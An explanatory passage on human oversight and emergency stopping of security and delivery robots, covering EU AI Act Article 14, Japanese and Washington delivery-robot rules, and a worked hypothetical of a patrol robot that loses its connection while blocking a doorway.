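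Under Article 14 of the second law, the AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. They should also stay aware of the danger of automation bias. The article does not generally require them to confirm each action.

The one exception applies when a high-risk system identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for the police where it would be disproportionate.

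Whether the oversight duty applies at all depends on what the AI does:

- A sprinkler bulb or a simple loop in the road is not AI.
- A patrol robot that recognises faces is high-risk.
- AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic is also high-risk, which could include software that decides when to raise a barrier on a public road.
- The Act gives fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component of critical infrastructure, so AI that triggers gas in a data centre may count.
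- Software that labels guns without identifying anybody does not clearly fit any category on the list.

The last of these is the most surprising, given what happened to Taki Allen. A European school could probably install a gun detector like the one at Kenwood without meeting Article 14's requirements for human oversight, although its exam-monitoring software would have to meet them because it would be classed as high-risk.

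An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the uses on the Act's own list, such as face recognition, and the later one to AI inside products that already have their own safety law. Robots count as machinery, and lawmakers have been trying to avoid duplicate rules for the same safety function, so a robot's maker may meet some of these duties through the Machinery Regulation instead. At the end of 2026, neither Article 14 nor the supervisory function was yet binding on a patrol robot.

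### Delivery robots in Japan and Washington State

Pavement delivery robots share the patrol robot's surroundings but have a simpler job, and some governments have already regulated how people stop them.

Since April 2023, Japan has allowed small remotely operated robots to travel on pavements at up to 6 km/h, under much the same rules as pedestrians. The company must notify the local public safety commission before it starts operating, and a remote operator is responsible for the robot. Each robot must carry an emergency stop device, so people on the pavement do not have to rely on the operator to stop it.

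Washington State's 2019 law limits delivery robots to 6 miles an hour (9.7 km/h) and requires an operator to control or monitor them. Each robot must have brakes that bring it to a controlled stop, and a marker with the company's name and contact details. The law does not require a stop button for passers-by, but someone whose path a robot is blocking can call the company.

The difference in speed limits matters as much as the stop button. If a robot takes half a second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s², it needs about 1.5 m to stop at the Japanese limit and 3.1 m at the Washington limit. A child could step out of a doorway much less than 3 m in front of it.

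Neither statute sets a time limit for the operator to respond. This may not matter much for a robot carrying groceries, because it can stand still until someone answers. It matters more for a robot that is deliberately blocking someone's way, because standing still keeps that person blocked.

### A robot in a doorway

In a hypothetical case, an operator sends a 40 kg four-legged patrol robot to stand in the back door of an apartment building at 2 a.m. and keep out a man who has been trying car doors. The robot's mobile connection then fails.

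The robot has to detect a lost connection itself, because an operator looking at a frozen picture may think that nothing is happening. It can exchange a short message with the control room five times a second and treat one second without a reply as a lost connection. Suppose the connection drops for more than one second 30 times a night, but for more than five seconds only twice. A robot that left its doorway after one second would do so 30 times a night. It is better for the robot to stop approaching people after one second and leave the doorway only after five.

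A fire alarm should override that wait, whether or not the link is working. The alarm panel must signal the robot directly by local radio, since the fire may have brought down the network.

To reach a safe state, the robot should walk slowly to a spot beside the door that the installer chose in advance, sit down and then cut the power to its legs. Its sensors have to work throughout, because nobody is watching the movement. The usual approach of stopping and switching off is wrong here because it would leave 40 kg of metal lying in an exit in the dark. An ordinary door lets through a little under one person a second, so if the robot blocked it completely for 30 seconds, about 24 people could be waiting behind it.

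Under European law, a machine must not operate without its supervisory function, and a strict reading would forbid even those few steps. Counting them as part of stopping is more sensible, but a maker can't be sure that an inspector will agree.

The maker can avoid most of the difficulty by never letting the robot stand in the doorway. Microsoft's *5.1 Robot Safety Basics*, a set of company safety rules, prohibits mobile robots from stopping in front of emergency exits. From a metre to one side, the robot could still film the man and speak to him. It could no longer block his way, but keeping the exit clear matters much more.

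If the owner insists on putting the robot in a doorway, people need a handle for dragging it out of the way. An emergency stop alone makes things worse, because it turns off the motors and leaves the robot in place. Dragging a 40 kg robot across a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 takes about 196 newtons. The *Life Safety Code* allows no more than 133 newtons to set a door moving, and a robot in the way should not be harder to move than the door. Smooth skids that cut the coefficient to 0.2 reduce the force to 78 newtons. A person in a wheelchair may still be unable to reach down and pull, so the handle is only a backup for the automatic retreat.

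Someone trying to get in could jam the signal or set off the fire alarm, and the robot would move aside, just as a thief can open a delayed exit lock in a shop. The alternative is a robot that keeps an exit shut whenever its operator can't see who is behind the door.

When the connection returns, the robot should stay seated until the operator restarts it deliberately. The operator needs to look at the picture first, because a resident may be leaning over the robot. If somebody pressed the emergency stop, a person on site has to release the button.

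The robot must store its log on board because it can't send anything while the link is down. The log should show the last message the robot received, when it began to move, what its sensors detected on the way and whether anyone used the button or the handle. For self-learning safety software, the Machinery Regulation requires makers to enable records of safety decisions to be kept for one year, but the owner should keep the log for at least three years because an injured person can normally claim within that time.

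The installer should test the whole sequence at every door by unplugging the network while the robot is standing there, and repeat the test after each software update.

### What no standard settles

These documents all cover how to stop a machine, but they give very little guidance on when a security robot may act. A maker can build a pepper-spray robot that fully complies with ISO 13850, because that standard covers only the emergency stop function.

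This is partly deliberate, because safety engineers normally treat every injury as a failure. They can specify how gently a robot should touch a person by accident, but they have no method for deciding how much it should frighten, block or hurt someone on purpose. The closest rule is Article 14's requirement that two people confirm a face match, which covers the person's identity but not what the machine may do to them.

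There is therefore no agreed threshold for when a robot may use a deterrent, such as sounding a siren, flashing a strobe light or standing in someone's path, without human confirmation. Two robots of the same certified model would pass the same tests even if one owner set theirs to play a loud spoken warning to anyone who lingers for ten seconds and the other set theirs to speak only when an operator presses a key.
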